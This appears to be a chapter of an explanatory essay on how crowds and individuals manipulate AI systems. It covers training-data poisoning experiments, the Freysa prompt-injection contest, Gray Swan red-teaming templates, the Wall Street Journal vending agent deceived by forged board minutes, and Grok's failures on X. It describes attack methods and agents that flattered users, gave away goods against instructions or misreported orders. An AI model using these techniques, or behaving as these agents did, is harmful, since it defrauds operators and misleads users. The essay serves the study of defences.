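Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 200 poisoned ratings mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones from a public dataset. They used KTO, a training method that makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted answers less likely. They then asked the model about wags without mentioning coins and had it choose between a true answer and a false one. It picked the false one 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to the end of the coin prompt. Since 51%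 is about what guessing would produce, the simpler attack removed the model's preference for the true answer without making it clearly prefer the false one.

A second experiment used fake financial news. The model accepted it 34% of the time before training and 73% of the time after training on 100 poisoned ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share of the total. They suggest this is because the poisoned ratings all push in one direction, while the ordinary ones concern other matters and do little to cancel them. If that is right, a service with millions of ratings is less safe than it looks, because an attacker can pick a subject that hardly anyone else is rating. Honest users would push back on a popular subject, but the experiment did not include such opposition.

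The attack was much less effective when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 ratings, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model gave the same answers about wags and the news as it had before the attack. With 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, it gave the planted answer 16% of the time. The attack worked better on computer code. After 2,000 ratings, 200 of them poisoned, 60% of the model's programs switched off a standard security check on internet connections. This is probably because the model already knew how to write such code, and the ratings only had to make it write it more often.

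Hillel and colleagues also tried DPO, another common training method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They call the effects comparable, but the planted answer appeared in only 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones. So a few hundred ratings can make a small model more likely to do something it can already do. There is only weak evidence that such ratings can plant a new fact that then comes up in ordinary conversation, and none of these experiments involved a commercial service with its own safeguards.

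Theory also gives little reason to expect AI agents to resist such manipulation. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) examines when the people who rate a model's answers have an incentive to misreport their preferences; a method is strategyproof if they have none. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Kleine Buening and colleagues that the usual method is not strategyproof when raters' choices are partly random. A rater can misreport the strength of a preference, and so steer the model, by changing how often they choose one answer over another. But in the limiting case where raters can lie only about which answer they prefer, the method becomes a strategyproof voting rule.

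The choice of who rates which answers can change a model's behavior, even if every rating is honest and nobody does extra work. Suppose Alice tends to find health answers unsafe and Bob tends to find political answers unsafe. If Alice rates the health answers and Bob the political ones, both subjects will look more dangerous than if the two had swapped. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, tested this with recorded judgments from 104 people on a chatbot's answers. They used each person's past judgments to decide which three of 104 answers that person would rate, then trained a small model on the results. On one set of answers, the trained model flagged 72% of new answers as unsafe, compared with 16% when the assignment ignored past judgments. On another set the figures were 5% and 0%, so the size of the effect depended heavily on the material.

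In that study, the manipulator is whoever assigns the work, not the crowd. But users of a chat service choose which answers to rate, and a group that concentrated on one subject might produce a similar imbalance even if every rating were honest. This is an extrapolation, because raters in the experiment couldn't choose what to rate.

Some systems are harder for one person to influence. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment with a large model that suggests songs to continue a playlist. Adding one song to many playlists in the training data made the model recommend it more often, while changing a single playlist had little impact. The experiment was meant to show how listeners could help little-known artists by acting together. People can also influence a model more slowly, without an account with the company, by planting text on public web pages. *Pretraining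 Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines how much of this text remains after developers collect and filter their training data.

### What deployed systems do differently from Tay

Tay was supposed to learn while it talked, so Microsoft could not test each change before the public saw it. Developers now usually wait and run some tests before they release an updated model. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write that most providers train on fixed datasets or use paid raters, and release a new model only every few months. Some experimental chat models learn from each message, but in the version that Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) study in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, the changes are discarded when the session ends, so one user's messages never affect another user's copy.

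Cursor, the code-editor company where Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain work, is much closer to Tay. Its Tab model suggests edits to programmers, and their decisions to accept or reject them feed into the next version within about two hours. In a simplified version of the training, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If programmers accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected score is

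0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model learns to show it only when p is above 25%.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many hostile users it would take to suppress a good suggestion, though Cursor's actual reward is more complicated. Suppose honest programmers accept the suggestion 30% of the time and hostile ones always reject it. The overall rate falls below 25% once more than a sixth of the people who see it are hostile. That is a large crowd if the suggestion is common, but if only a dozen people ever see it, three would be enough.

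Cursor can release a new version of Composer, its larger coding model, every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects users' reactions, retrains the model and runs a set of tests, then releases the new version only if it finds no significant decline. The reactions include whether users keep the model's edits in their code. Faking this signal takes more effort than pressing a thumbs-up button, though someone could still do it with a throwaway project.

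Tests catch only the problems they are designed to detect, as OpenAI found in April 2025 after it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version did well in the company's standard tests and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Three days after the rollout began, it was clear that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

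Nobody had attacked the model. OpenAI believes that several changes combined to cause the problem and that user ratings probably made it worse, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. A hostile crowd could more easily push a model in a direction that ordinary users already favour, because those users' honest ratings would help.

A reward aimed at one group of users can also affect everyone else. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI applied the reward only to that personality, but during training the habit grew by nearly the same proportion elsewhere. The reward came from OpenAI's own training rather than from users, but the effects of poisoned ratings from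 one part of a service might spread in the same way.

A planted falsehood about an obscure subject would be harder to notice than flattery or goblins. When Hillel and colleagues gave their poisoned models a general knowledge test, the scores hardly changed, so a company that checks only for an overall decline would release such a model. The company would have to test the model on that subject, or notice that one account had supplied most of the ratings on it.

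## Freysa, 2024: paying for each attempt to persuade an agent

In Freysa, a game that opened on 22 November 2024, players paid to send messages to an AI agent that guarded a pot of cryptocurrency. The first to talk it into handing over the money could keep it. Players learned whether a message had worked as soon as the agent replied, whereas people who poison a model's ratings may never find out. After 481 messages had failed, the sender of the 482nd won about $47,000.

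### The rules

The agent, also called Freysa, was a language model with a tool that could send the whole pot to the writer of a message. Its instructions prohibited giving anyone money and stated that this rule could not change. According to Starlog's *Freysa*, no person reviewed its decisions, and a blockchain program paid out automatically if the model approved a transfer. Anyone could read the instructions and the source code. Willison (2024), who distrusts such challenges when the prompt is hidden, considered this a strength of the game.

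The first message cost $10, and each message raised the price of the next by 0.78%, up to a cap of $4,500. The developers added 70% of every fee to the pot, which started at $3,000 according to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*. Messages could be up to 1,000 characters long and appeared in a chat that everyone could read. If nobody had won after 1,500 messages, a timer would have started, and the game would have ended after an hour without a new message. The last sender would have received 10% of the pot, and the players would have shared the rest according to how many messages each had sent.

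The game attracted 195 players. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* describes some posing as security auditors and others making philosophical or emotional appeals. One player, quoted in The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), argued that paying would build mutual trust. The winner, known as p0pular.eth, convinced the model that its tool for paying money out was meant for accepting money, then offered a donation. The developers soon ran two similar rounds, which players also won, taking $12,920 and $20,843.

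### The crowd as a search process

Each player wanted the money for themselves, but between them they were searching for a message that worked. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one does not affect the chances of another. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

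1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each message has a 1-in-500 chance of working (p = 0.2%), 482 messages have a 62% chance of including at least one that works, and 1,500 messages have a 95% chance. In the formula, the chance depends on the number of attempts, not the number of people, so one patient attacker could do as well as a crowd.

The 0.2% estimate is one success divided by 482 attempts, and a single success is too little data to estimate p precisely. With the first success at message 482, the 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 0.005% to 0.8%.

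The attempts were also not independent. Players could read every failure, drop the approaches that got nowhere and improve the ones that seemed to come close, so later messages probably had a better chance than earlier ones. Some players may also have tested messages privately on their own copy of the agent, since its code and instructions were public, although SourcePulse notes that the developers did not specify the exact model. If any did, players tried more messages than the 482 they paid for.

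However, many attempts in a contest are rewordings of the same idea, so when one fails, the others probably will too. If the 482 messages had contained only 50 distinct ideas, each with a 0.2% chance, the crowd's chance of winning would have been under 10%. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how misleading a count of attacks can be. Researchers trained one copy of a small model to resist 7,132 working attacks from one automated tool, and another copy to resist 4,282 from a second tool. When they tried new attacks on both, the copy trained on the larger collection gave way, at worst, in 19 of 40 test tasks, and the other in 11. The researchers attributed this at least partly to repetition, because a tool that finds one successful trick tends to keep using it.

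Starlog reports that the agent's context held at least ten earlier messages from players, so its responses could also change during the game. Those attempts might have made the agent more likely to refuse, or given the next player something to build on. One game can't show which effect was stronger.

### Why the rising fee did not protect the pot

Message number n cost 10 × 1.0078^(n−1) dollars. The fees form a geometric series, so 482 messages should have brought in

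10 × (1.0078^482 − 1) / 0.0078 ≈ $52,960.

Seventy per cent of this is about $37,070, and adding the starting $3,000 brings the pot to about $40,070. The Block reports a prize of $47,316, which is 18% higher. The last fee was also higher than the formula's $420, at $449 according to The Block and $444 according to Willison. Players paid in ether, a cryptocurrency, and a rise in its dollar price during the week could account for part of the difference. But a 7% rise, which would explain The Block's last fee, would bring the pot to only about $42,900, some $4,400 less than the reported prize.

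By the pricing formula, players paid about $110 per message on average. The Decoder reports an average of $418.93 and says fees reached $4,500, but neither figure can be right. At that average, the 482 messages would have cost about $202,000. The $4,500 was the cap, which the price would have reached only at message 788.

Whether a fee puts off someone who is playing for money depends on how it compares with the prize. Ignoring the consolation payments, an attempt is worth making if the player's chance of success is greater than the fee divided by the pot:

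- For the first message, the fee was $10 and the pot $3,000, so a player needed a chance of about 0.33%.
- For message 482, the fee was about $420 and the pot, by the formula, about $39,800. A player needed a chance of about 1.06%.

The fee had risen 42-fold, but the chance of success a player needed to break even had only about tripled. If the pot had stayed at $3,000, the last player would have needed a 14% chance. Under Freysa's rules, the break-even chance could never go much above 1.1%, because the pot grew towards about 90 times the current fee (0.7/0.0078). Once the fee reached its cap, each further message would have added $3,150 to the pot without raising the next player's fee, so the break-even chance would have started to fall. Each new player also had more failed attempts to learn from.

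The fee kept some people away. High costs had scared off many players, according to a statement given to The Block in Freysa's name, and the developers lowered the fee cap to $20 for the second round. But someone with a promising idea still had good reason to pay, particularly if fewer rivals were left, and the agent could lose the pot by giving that one person the wrong reply.

### Public contests since Freysa

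A few months later, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a much larger contest. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for a share of $171,800 by trying to make agents break their operators' rules. They made about 1.8 million attempts across 44 scenarios, including one in which the attacker tried to obtain another patient's medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) counts over 62,000 successes, or about 3.4% of attempts. The agents were built on 22 models, all of which failed repeatedly.

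The organisers then tried 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. For most models, ten tries per scenario were enough to produce violations in nearly all scenarios. Reusing successful attacks is another way attempts stop being independent, because a crowd that starts with past successes has much less searching to do.

A few people can produce much of such a collection. In the follow-up competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, successes against some models rose sharply when contestants found a reusable template. The most versatile template presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel. With small changes, it worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues found five such families of attack, and in four of them a single contestant made every successful attack.

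Newer models are harder to attack. Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, told Fortune that in the company's first contest, in September 2024, clever contestants could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day. He thinks models have since become substantially more robust and that fewer people are now able and willing to attack them (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models score too well on the commonly used robustness tests for the tests to be informative. OpenAI has therefore trained a model to look for new attacks.

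The choice of model still makes a large difference. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. If attempts were independent, a crowd would have even odds of breaking GPT-6.1 Terra after about 230 tries and Nemotron after six. The earlier contests used different tasks, so these rates don't measure progress since 2025.

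### Two crowds that failed in 2026

In February 2026 the developer Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to email his AI assistant, Fiu, and trick it into revealing a secret file. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, counted 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in three days. Willison (2026) reports that by June about 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts without obtaining the secret. Fiu ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with only about fifteen lines of security instructions.

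The 6,000 attempts were not independent. After a few hundred attacks, Fiu began skipping emails that looked like more of the same, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, Fiu wrote in its memory that the volume suggested an organised security exercise. The number of attackers may therefore have made each one less likely to succeed. Even if the attempts had been independent, the result would only make a success rate above 0.05% unlikely. At a rate of 0.01%, all 6,000 would still fail about 55% of the time. Most attackers also sent one-off messages, and Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged twenty emails with the agent would be more dangerous. Willison takes the result as a sign that training against prompt injection is working, but would still not rely on it where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

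*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a second contest, which resembled Freysa more closely. Members of the public tried to make an agent in a simulated bank send money where it shouldn't. They made 4,371 attempts over 1,128 sessions, nearly all of them in one week in March, and nobody claimed the top prize of $5,000. The unclaimed prize is weak evidence about the model, however, because at the top level the agent's instructions told it to attempt the payment, and a separate program blocked every transfer.

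To see how models would do without that program, Uchibeke replayed the attacks on 14 of them. At the three levels where the agent was allowed to pay only approved recipients, the models sent money to someone else in 140 of 76,842 runs, or about 0.2%. Five models never did so. Those 140 payments came from 24 of the 790 sessions replayed at these levels, and a single session produced 67 of them. The 0.2% rate is therefore an average over a few contestants whose method worked repeatedly and a majority who had practically no chance. Uchibeke's company developed the blocking program, so it has an interest in showing that models need one, but others can check the counts in the published data.

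### Invited rivals and uninvited crowds

Freysa's players competed to push the agent away from its instructions, but the developers had invited these attacks and ran the game for that purpose. OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool*, an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, nevertheless classes the payout as an incident involving harm to property. It's hard to see who was harmed, since the pot was a prize funded mostly by the players' own fees.

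The contests are also an uncertain guide to ordinary agents because they invited people to attack. Prize money attracts skilled people who would otherwise have no reason to attack a particular bot, but rivalry gives them a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves. People attacking a bot for fun can share everything, and they may also be able to try for free. A crowd replying to a bot on a social network could send thousands of messages in a day, and the search formula applies to them with or without a prize.

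An agent that holds its own money gives people an incentive to manipulate it even without a contest. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) lists two such cases. In one, an outsider stole about $150,000 through a wallet linked to Grok. In the other, a stranger asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for about $320 in cryptocurrency and received tokens worth about $450,000 by the operator's estimate. The operator reported the payment as an error. Neither case required a crowd, but an agent that anyone can message is exposed to many more strangers than one that only its owner can use.

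The contests were in one way easier for the agents than ordinary work would be. Freysa could refuse every request for money and still follow its instructions, and Fiu could ignore suspicious emails because almost everyone who wrote to it was trying to trick it. An agent that runs a shop or answers customers has to grant most requests, including some that look odd.

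## The Wall Street Journal vending machine, 2025: a newsroom talks a shop agent into giving goods away

In mid-November 2025, The Wall Street Journal let an AI agent run a snack shop in its newsroom. Over the next three weeks, staff talked the agent into giving away almost everything it stocked. Joanna Stern, the columnist who looked after the machine, describes the trial in the Journal article *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025).

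Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, set up the trial with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses. Anthropic's employees had spent months trying to trick an earlier version of the agent and were losing interest. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company brought in the newsroom to test the agent against people outside the company's control.

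The shop was a cabinet with a fridge attached and a touchscreen for payment. It had no locks or sensors, so customers paid on trust, and Stern stocked the shelves herself. The agent, Claudius, ran on Claude. It looked for products online, decided what to order, set the prices on the touchscreen and dealt with customers on Slack, a workplace chat app. It had instructions to make a profit and $1,000 to start with. A person had to approve every purchase in the first version, but the second version could place orders of up to $80 by itself.

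### How prices fell to zero

At first only a handful of people were in the Slack channel, and Claudius was strict. It refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions" and would not sell cigarettes. The Journal then opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists.

Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent hours trying to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in the basement of Moscow State University. After they had exchanged more than 140 messages, Claudius announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", a two-hour event at which everything would be free, and described it as market research.

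Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, got the free period extended. He told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and had to stop charging. Claudius set every price to zero, although Barry had made up the rule and it's unclear how free snacks would have remedied a breach of privacy.

Around the same time, Claudius agreed to buy a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", several bottles of wine and a live fish. All of them arrived, and staff got them for free. By then the shop had lost more than $1,000. The article's headline puts the loss at hundreds of dollars, perhaps because the newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

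Human approval didn't prevent these purchases. Stern had to approve them, so she presumably approved the PlayStation. As a reporter testing the machine, she had little reason to block a bad purchase.

### A supervisor and a forged board meeting

After a week, Anthropic and Andon Labs switched to the second version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of Sonnet 3.7. They also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to supervise Claudius. The two agents discussed the business in a private chat that Stern could read. Seymour ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius again turned down requests for lower prices and special items.

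Long came back with forged documents. One was a PDF purporting to show that the shop was a public-benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose, which in this case supposedly included "fun, joy and excitement" for the Journal's employees. She also wrote minutes of a board meeting that never took place, naming people in the Slack channel as board members. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and stopped all sales for profit.

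Claudius told Seymour that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and that this looked like attempted fraud. Seymour replied that Claudius should accept nothing until one of four named people confirmed the meeting on the record. But after more discussion with Claudius, Seymour accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again.

Asking for confirmation was sensible, but Stern doesn't mention any of the four giving it. Seymour had set the condition in a chat message, and apparently nothing in the software enforced it. The witnesses were also poor choices, since one was Stern and another was called Rob, presumably the Rob Barry who had invented the privacy rule.

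### Why one persuasive colleague was enough

Claudius could not check a claim of authority. A real company rule, an invented one and a set of forged minutes would all have reached it as text from colleagues. A human shopkeeper could have phoned the legal department about Barry's demand, but Claudius could only judge whether the message was plausible. Agents in other experiments in 2025 and 2026 also obeyed people who were not their owners.

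Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a cruder deception. The company was then running seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related firms, with more than 500 users, and people tried to fool the agents several times a day at each site. The agents could see only the name on each Slack account. Some users copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went through because Andon Labs required a person to make the final purchase. Showing the agents a unique number for each account would have exposed the copied profile, but it would not have stopped Long or Barry, who used their own names and lied about the company.

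The agents also carried behavior over from one customer's conversation to another's. At one Andon Labs machine, a customer asked the agent to put a "trust" score and a "business" score in every message. The agent began giving other customers scores too, and Andon Labs thought it pursued them far more than profit. During a "happy hour" when everything cost $1, the same agent agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck and let another customer have $50,000 of credit for $1,000. By its own figures, it had promised goods costing about $493,000 for $40. It cancelled the orders after a customer warned it about its finances and it asked Andon Labs for guidance.

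At the Journal, any success was even more valuable to the attackers because the touchscreen prices applied to everyone and lasted until somebody changed them. A prank on the remote-work bot had altered one reply, but Barry changed what all his colleagues paid. Few of them had a reason to object, since they got free snacks. In Twitch Plays Pokémon, by contrast, griefers held up the other players, many of whom fought back.

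A shared channel can also help an agent if some people in it want the agent to succeed. When an Anthropic employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, Claudius and Seymour were both ready to agree. A colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and Seymour cancelled the plan. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped keep it focused on that goal, whether the reminder came from Andon Labs staff or a well-meaning customer.

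### Whether a full context window explains the collapse

Anthropic and Andon Labs told Stern that Claudius's behaviour might have deteriorated because its context window had filled up. As instructions, conversations and records accumulate, a model can more easily lose track of its goals and limits. The amount of text was already a problem in Anthropic's first office trial, where the company gave Claudius a note-taking tool because the shop's full history would not have fitted in its context window.

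Some of the evidence supports this explanation. Claudius held firm with a few users but gave way as dozens of people negotiated with it, and Long first succeeded only after a very long exchange. The explanation also fits the fact that reminders help, since a reminder puts the goal back among the most recent messages.

The explanation works less well for the forged minutes. Claudius said they were probably fraudulent, and Seymour knew what confirmation to ask for. The agents gave in only after talking to each other. In *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson suggests that when agents talk to each other for several hours, their context fills with each other's messages and holds less information from outside, so they drift back towards being the helpful assistants they were trained to be. If he is right, what the context contains matters as well as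 how full it is.

The agents' helpfulness may be the larger part of the problem, since agreeing to a lower price is the quickest way to help a customer who asks for one. Andon Labs' agents gave discounts despite explicit instructions not to, and Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's mistakes came from its training to be helpful.

The newsroom trial can't separate these explanations, because the number of users, the length of the history and the pressure on the agents all grew together. Showing the forged minutes to a newly started pair of agents would have been a simple test. If they had also given in, a full context could not have been the main cause. The model may also have been unusually weak. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, told Stern that it had fewer guardrails than the models Anthropic's customers use.

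### What helped in Anthropic's own offices

Anthropic's shop in San Francisco allows a rough comparison of the two versions. The first, in 2025, ran on Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. Customers talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, and many others used those discounts to lower their own prices. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave other items away. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. After an employee questioned this, Claudius announced an end to discount codes but offered them again within days.

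For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models, first Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and better tools. Claudius could always see what it had paid for an item, keep customer records, check suppliers' prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. New instructions made it look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price, and Anthropic counts this among the most effective changes. Prices went up, waits got longer, and weeks with a loss became rare.

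Seymour's contribution is less clear. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of giveaways by half. But when Claudius asked for permission to treat a customer leniently, Seymour agreed about eight times as often as it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop revenue. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money in spite of Seymour.

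A supervisor is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the agent it supervises. Suppose 10% of tricks fool the agent and 10% fool the supervisor. If the two fail independently, only 1% of tricks get past both, but if the same tricks fool both, 10% still get through. Claudius and Seymour ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. They also influenced each other. Axel Backlund, Andon Labs' other founder, told Latent Space that Seymour started out strict about margins but would make an exception when Claudius explained that a customer was in a difficult situation.

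The vote that Claudius held among Anthropic's employees to choose the supervisor's name also went wrong. One employee convinced Claudius that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, had said that every Apple employee backed his suggestion, and Claudius credited the suggestion with 164,000 votes. A Sybil attack normally requires creating fake accounts, but here a single unsupported claim was enough. Later in the same vote, Claudius announced that an employee had won the job of chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take it back from him.

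It's unclear what improved the results in the second phase, because Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions at overlapping times. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, so their attacks on prices were probably weaker. The Journal trial is a partial check because it exposed the second version to new attackers, who got everything for free. Looking up costs can stop an agent from accidentally underpricing a metal cube, but it doesn't protect against a customer who claims the board has abolished prices.

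### Andon Labs' agents in 2026

Newer models seem to resist customers better. Backlund said that Claudius, running on the latest Sonnet model, had become less likely to quote prices that were too low and so needed less supervision from Seymour. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test like the Journal's, in which about 25 Fortune journalists tried to break Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. One editor used Claude to write a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and presented a request as officially approved. Vendo rejected it. Vendo also refused to supply firearms and marijuana, whereas Claudius had eventually offered the Journal's staff stun guns and cigarettes.

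This looks like progress, but Fortune's group was smaller, and Lichtenberg describes no attempt as patient as Long's. Requests for a gun may also be easier for an agent to refuse than requests for a free snack, because safety training covers weapons much more directly than shop discounts.

Vendo had more trouble with the number of requests. It received dozens at once, lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when it had not bought them. The night before the conference, it ordered everything in a rush. A crowd could therefore disrupt such an agent without deceiving it, by making many ordinary requests at once. Andon Labs had a similar problem with Claudius, which had to jump between as many as ten Slack threads. The company split Claudius into parallel branches that handle separate threads and share some memory. The split might also limit how much one customer's conversation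 affects another's, though Backlund described it as a way to improve service.

Andon Labs' larger businesses have lost money for more ordinary reasons. Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with an AI manager called Luna, opened in April 2026 with $100,000 and had $60,000 left by September, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). High costs and a lack of customers explain the losses better than discounts do, although a clerk interviewed in Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* said that customers asked Luna for discounts more consistently than they did anything else. Good Morning America reported early figures of about $7,500 a month in rent and $15,000 spent on stock, against $2,000 in sales. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) recounts several mistakes by the agent running the company's café there, including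 an order for 120 eggs that it placed without any customer's persuasion, although the café has no stove.

### Colleagues rather than strangers

The Journal's staff were identifiable colleagues using their own names, unlike an anonymous crowd, and Anthropic had invited them to test the machine. Forging board minutes could ordinarily get someone fired, but here it gave the journalists material for a story. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how often colleagues would attack a shop agent that their employer relied on. Strangers would have less to fear from being caught, and they might have kept the PlayStation that the staff returned.

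Individuals also took most of the decisive steps. Stern names only Long and Barry as the people who made the shop free, and nothing in her account shows that either needed the other journalists' help. The size of the group still mattered, because it raised the odds that someone would spend hours convincing the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine. The other journalists' messages may also have made the agent easier to persuade, if the explanation about context is right.

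Claims of authority were harder for Claudius to handle than they would be for a bot on a public social network. Such a bot could in principle ignore every claim of authority in the replies it receives, because its operator can instruct it privately. Andon Labs' employees sometimes guide their agents through the same Slack channels that customers use, so an agent that ignored all instructions there would miss some genuine ones. But since the Journal knew who worked for it, Andon Labs could have given Claudius a staff directory and a list of the people allowed to change its rules, and had the software reject changes from anyone else.

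## Grok on X, 2025 and 2026

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, takes requests from anyone with an account on X, Musk's social network, formerly Twitter. The Journal's reporters, by contrast, were colleagues whom their employer could identify. Grok's three most serious failures between July 2025 and May 2026 had different causes: a fault in xAI's code, a trend among users, and one person who wanted money.

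### A bot that anyone can summon

X has included Grok since December 2024. A user who writes "@grok" in a reply, under their own post or a stranger's, gets an answer in the same thread. Grok's input includes the request and often the earlier posts, and it can search X and the web. Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, reported a researcher's finding that Grok's standing instructions began with the user's name, username and location, so part of its input came from the profile of the user asking.

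Most people use Grok for ordinary things. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites earlier research which found that users mostly ask Grok for information, have it check claims or bring it into arguments.

Grok has no rule for combining users' requests, because each reply answers only one. A well-meaning majority therefore can't outvote a hostile user. Each reply appears under Grok's name to everyone who opens the thread, including the people it concerns. Other software can also read the reply, and may act on it if a developer has set that up.

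### Sixteen hours in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic stereotypes and called itself "MechaHitler". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* describes one of the worst exchanges, in which a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot. Grok gave a name, accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in a recent flood in Texas, and made an antisemitic remark about the surname. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced what appears to be the same video to a TikTok post from 2021, four years before the flood. The X account that Grok had tagged seemed unrelated to the woman. When other users asked Grok what it meant, it answered with more stereotypes.

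xAI published its explanation late that Friday. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, it had updated some code that ran before the language model and had accidentally brought back old instructions. As The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains, one of these made Grok match its replies to the tone of other people's posts, extremist ones included. The update was live for 16 hours, about as long as Tay's whole run on Twitter. That puts its end at 6 p.m. Eastern time on 8 July, which is roughly when, by PolitiFact's timeline, Grok began to call its earlier posts an error and to condemn Nazism.

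xAI deleted many of the posts. It also said it had started to block hate speech before Grok posted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). The apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), adds that xAI had removed the old code and reorganised the whole system. Willison (2025) noticed a further change to Grok's instructions a few days later. When people asked about its identity or preferences, Grok was no longer to trust what the web or X said about it. Its own worst replies were by then all over the internet, where a search could find them and feed them back to it.

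If xAI's account is right, many users steered Grok without trying to, because it copied the tone of their posts. Some probably provoked it on purpose once they saw what it would say, but by xAI's account the same behavior could have happened without a coordinated raid.

Musk gave two other explanations. On 9 July he said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. On 12 July, just after xAI had said the underlying language model was not to blame, he complained of "too much garbage" in that model. The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* points to another possible cause, a since-deleted instruction that encouraged politically incorrect comments as long as they seemed well sourced.

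All of these may have contributed. A bot can mirror an extremist post only if its model can write that way, and an instruction to be politically incorrect probably made this more likely. But xAI was responsible for the old code, the instruction and the model, and a developer is also responsible for a bot that complies too readily with strangers.

### The image requests of January 2026

On 29 December 2025 xAI launched a feature that let users have Grok edit photographs in public replies. Within days, many users were asking it to undress real people or put them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results. Most of the people in the photographs were women, and some were children.

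Fontana and colleagues explain why this was easier than before. Making such an image used to require a special tool and a photograph of the victim, and the person who made it in private then had to publish it somewhere else. On X, the photograph was often already in the thread, and a single reply to Grok was enough to create the image and publish it.

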